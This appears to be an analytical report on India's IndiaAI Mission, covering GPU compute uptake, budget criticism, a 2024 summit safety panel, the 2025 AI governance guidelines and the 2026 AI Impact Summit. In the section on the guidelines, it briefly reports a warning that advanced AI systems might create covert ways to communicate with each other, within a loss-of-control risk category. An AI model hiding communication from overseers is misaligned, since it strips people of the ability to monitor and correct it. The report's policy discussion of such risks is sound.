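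Startups have a smaller share of the projects than the talk at the summit implied. The Mission had approved 190 projects by March 2026, including 78 from government entities and 46 from startups and small businesses, according to Lokmat Times.

### More GPUs than customers

India had broken Gupta's vicious circle by getting the GPUs first, but too few customers had followed. In October 2026, a senior official told Business Standard, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The providers had asked to sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates, and the government had agreed, so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand picked up.

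The government also changed the terms of its latest bidding round, for another 10,000 GPUs. It will buy five years of GPU time from the winners and allocate it as people apply. Under the model that Singh described at the summit, companies bore the risk that nobody would rent their chips. The state will now bear much of that risk. At the average bid of Rs 115 an hour, running 10,000 GPUs continuously for five years would cost about Rs 5,000 crore. That exceeds the Rs 4,563 crore that Rajya Sabha's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024) gives as the Mission's total computing budget, although users' payments may cover part of the cost.

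The government has also departed from Singh's model by ordering its own computer for a state data centre in Delhi. It will run at about 1.1 exaflops, or roughly a billion billion calculations a second.

Several practical problems may have kept users away. In *India's AI compute race* (2026), Akshita Singh interviewed consultants and researchers who thought developers needed more than cheap chips. Abhijeet Kate of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions said a seven-day limit on leases made it risky to fine-tune a model (adapt an existing one with further training), and that founders wanted predictable access more than lower prices. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, pointed to past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a state supercomputer for AI.

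Subbarao also complained that many of the GPUs were better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. The complaint doesn't fit the first round, in which nearly 70 percent of the chips were H100s, a standard choice for training. Having many GPUs better suited to running models may not be a serious problem either, since Kate said over 60 percent of startups asking for GPUs wanted them for that purpose.

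Yotta plans to order 95,000 NVIDIA GPUs, about two and a half times the Mission's pool, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026), so it does not seem worried about demand. The low uptake may therefore have more to do with how the Mission distributes computing time, or whom it serves, than with demand for GPUs in general. Spare capacity could also help India share computing power with other countries, as it had proposed within GPAI. Aryan's *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs* (September 2025) reported that Vaishnaw said the government planned to do this with some countries of the Global South.

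### Does the Mission spend too much on compute?

The Mission's budget gives 44 percent to computing and less than 2 percent to datasets, a ratio of 23 to 1. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that this is the wrong way round, because computing gets cheaper every year without India's help and chips are nearly worthless within a decade. Sahdev sees India's wealth of languages as its real advantage, and so thinks public money should go into data. Subbarao similarly told Akshita Singh that even 50,000 H100s "will not save you" if there is too little text in Indian languages to train on. Ganesh Ramakrishnan raised the same concern on the summit's language-model panel.

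Under the original model, the providers own the GPUs and bear the loss as the hardware ages, so Sahdev's claim that India is "buying a perishable good" does not fit that model. The claim applies better to the new bidding round, in which the state will commit to five years of computing time in advance.

Vaishnaw defends shared computing power as a way to keep AI from belonging to a few companies. "Common compute is a very important principle of democratizing technology", he said in May 2025. The government's press office, PIB, made the same case in February 2026, contrasting India with countries where a few corporations control the most advanced infrastructure. Despite the criticism, Vaishnaw said in July that India would add more capacity, according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026).

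This is a good argument for sharing GPUs widely, but it does not refute the claim that Indian developers lack data more than chips. The official's admission about low uptake is stronger evidence for the critics than anything in the budget. Data may simply cost less than computing, and allocated money is not always spent. The Rs 111.85 crore of subsidies reported in 2025 was only about 2.5 percent of the compute allocation.

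Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Akshita Singh that India should concentrate its GPUs on "a few deserving players", because scale matters so much in building the most advanced models. The Mission was already doing this in mid-2025, when one company had over 90 percent of the allotted GPUs, although ministers spoke of democratising technology.

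## What was said about safe AI, and how far did it carry into the 2026 AI Impact Summit?

Speakers at the summit's safety session discussed fairness, liability and jobs, but the record contains nothing about dangers from the most advanced AI models. Several of their ideas reappeared in the governance guidelines that MeitY published in November 2025. The link to the AI Impact Summit of February 2026 is weaker, because that summit was part of an international series that began in Britain.

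### What the panel proposed

The session, "Ensuring Safety, Trust, and Governance in the AI Age", took place on the evening of 3 July, at the same time as the one on sharing AI resources. GPAI's entries for individual speakers are the best evidence of what was discussed. OpenGov Asia (2024) reported that the session "advocated for open-source technologies", but no speaker's entry mentions open source.

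Krishnan of MeitY called for a "techno-legal framework", which means building legal rules into a system's design so that the software enforces them automatically. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) cite an Indian system for sharing financial data, in which data moves only with a digital token that records consent. The method suits rules that software can check, such as one requiring consent to share a bank statement, but it is much harder to write code that checks whether a bank refused a loan fairly.

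Krishnan also saw lessons in nuclear disarmament and space exploration, though the only lesson GPAI recorded was "responsible use". Nuclear arms control depends on treaties and inspections, and Krishnan is not recorded as proposing either for AI. He expected job losses mainly in the West and thought India could gain better-paid work adapting AI and building applications. That may be too optimistic, since AI could also take over the office work that many Indians do for Western companies.

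Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, wanted strict rules in some sectors and more freedom in others. Ravindran pointed out that a system with 80 percent accuracy may do better on some kinds of cases than others, so uses such as healthcare need stronger guarantees. People also trust systems whose decisions they can understand, which in India requires explanations in many languages for people with very different levels of schooling.

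Deepak Goel of MeitY's cyber laws division wanted the law to hold companies and others accountable for outcomes rather than punish the technology. Goel relied mostly on existing law, including the Information Technology Act, which the government already used against misinformation.

Urvashi Aneja, founding director of the research group Digital Futures Lab, wanted more done before any harm occurred. Aneja proposed certification for each sector, consultation with the communities that AI affects, and "data cards" that would inform users about an AI product, like nutrition labels on food. Aneja also wanted public institutions, not startups, to decide what AI in healthcare should be for. Aneja said regulation had helped to create a market for electric vehicles, in reply to those who think it slows innovation.

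Goel's approach is cheaper for developers, but it works only if the people harmed find out that an AI system was responsible and can prove it. If a model rejects someone's loan application, that person may never learn that a model was involved. Data cards and certification would help, but every developer would have to pay for them, including those whose products harm nobody. GPAI's account contains no exchange between Goel and Aneja on this.

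Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT, was more worried about dependence on foreign AI. He argued that India's admired public digital systems for identity and payments would not give it "strategic autonomy" in AI. He said India also had to protect parts of its home market and invest in early industrial research, or risk becoming a "digital colony".

Timothy Curtis, director of UNESCO's New Delhi office, presented a set of 300 questions that governments can use to assess their readiness for AI. He thought the main problem was how AI amplifies existing social and political relations.

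### The missing subject

GPAI's entries do not cover AI systems escaping human control, AI helping people build weapons, or the testing of powerful models before release. Ravindran came closest by asking for better safety assurance when people apply AI to nuclear technology or life-critical decisions. But that concern is about where people use AI, since even a simple model can be dangerous in a nuclear reactor.

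At the session next door, Rudra Chaudhuri of Carnegie India suggested "the Safety Institute" as a model for shaping the international agenda. Britain and the United States already had institutes of that name for testing advanced models, but GPAI's summary does not specify which Chaudhuri meant.

The choice of panellists may explain the gap. None worked for a company that builds leading models, although Srinivas Narayanan of OpenAI had spoken at the summit that morning. The record is also incomplete, because GPAI lists the lawyer Arjun Goswami and the diplomat Mahaveer Singhvi as panellists but has no entry for either.

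### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

The government told the Rajya Sabha that by December 2024 it had consulted companies, academics, civil society and international bodies on the scope and operation of an AI safety institute. Vaishnaw announced the institute on 30 January 2025, according to NeGD's *Media Interaction on IndiaAI's safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025). IANS's *India likely to launch its own safe, affordable AI model* reported that the institute would take a "techno-legal approach", the term Krishnan had used at the summit.

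The institute is more a network than a laboratory. Universities and private partners join a central hub and take on projects under the Mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The AI Knowledge Consortium (2025), in *Neural Network*, called it a "virtual hub" and listed risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection among its subjects. More than a year later, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described tools and frameworks as under development. None of these sources mentions a test of a leading model.

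### The 2025 guidelines

MeitY released its governance guidelines on 5 November 2025. Seven of the 11 members of the drafting committee had spoken at the 2024 summit. Ravindran, who chaired the committee, and Sharma had both been on the safety panel. The other five were Abhishek Singh and Kavita Bhatia of MeitY, Debjani Ghosh, Kalika Bali of Microsoft, and Amlan Mohanty, who had moderated the infrastructure session. The remaining four committee members were the lawyer Rahul Matthan and three officials.

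The overlap is more likely to reflect India's small circle of AI policy experts, whom the government invites to most of its AI events and committees, than the summit's influence on the guidelines. Work on the guidelines had begun before the summit. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser, and that group formed a sub-committee that included Ravindran, Ghosh and Sharma. MeitY published the sub-committee's draft in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions, which the new committee then reviewed.

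The table compares the speakers' ideas with the committee's recommendations.

| Speaker | Idea in July 2024 | Guidelines of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnan | Techno-legal framework | Encouraged, for example for privacy and for identifying AI-generated content |
| Ravindran | Rules by sector, and explanations anyone can follow | Sector regulators enforce the law, and "Understandable by Design" is one of seven principles |
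| Goel | Liability for outcomes, mostly under existing law | No separate AI law for now, and liability that depends on function, risk and the care taken |
| Aneja | Data cards, certification and consultation | Mostly voluntary transparency reports and self-certification, after a public consultation |
| Sharma | Strategic autonomy | Support for Indian models and a secure GPU cluster, but no protected home market |
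| Curtis | UNESCO's readiness assessment | No recommendation to use it |

Krishnan's and Goel's ideas carried over best, which is unsurprising because both were officials of the ministry that published the guidelines. At the launch, Krishnan said the focus remained on "using existing legislation wherever possible", according to Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). But the committee softened Goel's emphasis on outcomes by proposing that a company that had taken proper care could face less liability for the same harm.

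Aneja's proposals were weakened the most. Aneja had said that India could make some disclosures mandatory, but the committee preferred voluntary measures that regulators might make compulsory as the industry matures. One of its principles is "Innovation over Restraint", and the title of LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) is a fair description. Companies with the most to hide are the least likely to report voluntarily. The committee partly recognised this, since it also wanted audits, peer monitoring and compulsory channels for complaints.

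The committee was more candid than the summit speakers about the limits of techno-legal methods. It examined a version of the consent system for AI training data and warned that privacy technology can lower models' performance on some benchmarks. It also found that the system has little role in governing a model's effects after training.

The committee went well beyond the safety session in listing loss of control over AI among six main types of risk. It warned that advanced systems might create covert ways to communicate with each other. Its remedies include human review of critical decisions, audit trails, and circuit breakers for systems too fast for people to supervise, such as automated trading.

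These safeguards apply mostly to organisations that use AI in sensitive sectors. The committee did not ask for compulsory tests of powerful models before release, and it told regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary. It wanted the Safety Institute to test AI systems for risks but left enforcement to sector regulators. A developer could therefore decline testing unless another rule required it.

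The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents, where organisations could report harm without fear of penalties. This may prove more useful than another set of principles, because the committee wanted India's risk rules to be based on evidence of actual harm, and the database could provide it.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit was the fourth in a series, according to Carnegie India (2025), which held an official pre-summit event that December. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-chaired the next one, in Seoul in May 2024. France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 with India as co-chair, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later. Participation grew from 27 countries at Bletchley Park to over 100 in Paris.

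The summits' emphasis also changed, as their names suggest. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the AI Impact Summit as "a decisive shift" from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. This shift suited India, whose officials had stressed wider access to AI in July 2024.

The 2026 summit opened on 16 February at Bharat Mandapam, where the 2024 event was held, and was far larger. Over 20 heads of state and 60 ministers took part, according to Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Moment* (2026). India chaired all seven working groups, each with co-chairs from other countries. Egypt and Kenya, for example, co-chaired the group on democratising AI resources, according to Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026).

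The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact followed the same seven themes. It appeared late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected, with the United States and China among its supporters, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). At first, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the total at 91.

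The text drew broad support partly because it requires little. It is not binding and contains no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that AI companies separately made voluntary "Frontier AI Impact Commitments".

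### How similar were the two agendas?

Five of the seven working groups of 2026 had a fairly close counterpart on IndiaAI's agenda for July 2024.

| Working group in 2026 | Closest sessions in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Safe and trusted AI | Safety, trust and governance |
| Democratising AI resources | Sharing AI resources, computing power and data |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | Real-world AI solutions and the Global South round table |
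| Human capital | Skills and civil servants' AI competence |
| Economic growth and social good | Real-world AI solutions, health and agriculture |
| Science | None |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | None |

The two new subjects are using AI to speed up scientific discovery and limiting the energy and other resources that AI consumes. Language models and startup funding had their own sessions in 2024 but no working group in 2026. Both were central to building an Indian AI industry, and a meeting of about 90 governments had less reason to discuss them.

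Access to AI was the theme that carried over most strongly into the 2026 summit. In July 2024, Vaishnaw promised to democratise the technology and "make it accessible to all". After the 2026 summit, he told reporters that the aim of "democratising Artificial Intelligence resources" had "been accepted by all", according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). This went further than the GPAI ministers' 2024 declaration, which did not mention access to computing power. But the principle was easy for governments to accept because it does not oblige them to share anything.

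The approach to safety changed less. The 2026 working group on safety was to turn global principles into compatible governance frameworks and strengthen oversight "while enabling innovation", much the same balance Krishnan had wanted. In the declaration, "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" is a foundation for building trust and "maximizing societal and economic benefits". Krishnan similarly warned in the foreword to the guidelines that weak safety measures could slow AI adoption. Concern about adoption gives governments a practical reason to care about bias and unreliable products, which put users off, but a weaker reason to restrain a powerful model that users like.

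### Did one summit lead to the other?

The case for a link rests on shared themes and people. The phrase "democratising AI resources" was in IndiaAI's 2024 agenda and became the name of a working group for the 2026 summit. Saurabh Garg, the head of India's statistics ministry, spoke in 2024 and later led that group. Ghosh also spoke in 2024 and led another of the 2026 working groups. GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi again during the 2026 summit.

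Much of what carried over predates July 2024, however. Safe and Trusted AI was already a pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, and in December 2023 GPAI's ministers had supported India's plan for sharing AI resources. India could have brought the same themes and experts to the 2026 summit without holding the 2024 one.

The documents about the 2026 summit link it more clearly to the separate series, which Carnegie India traces through Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. The Press Information Bureau's two background papers do not mention the July 2024 summit, and one calls the 2026 event "the first global AI summit to be hosted in the Global South". That description excludes the Global IndiaAI Summit, despite its name. The omission is weak evidence on its own, because a government promoting a new summit has little reason to mention an older, smaller one.

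Officials called the launch of the guidelines a milestone on the way to the 2026 summit. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), published the day before the summit opened, described the guidelines as "releasing in" the summit, although MeitY had unveiled them three months earlier.

India's co-chairing in Paris therefore better explains why it hosted the 2026 summit. The 2024 summit gave MeitY practice in running an international AI conference and a chance to try out its message, and India's year as GPAI chair may have strengthened its claim to host. But India had won the chair before July 2024 and would have held it without the summit.
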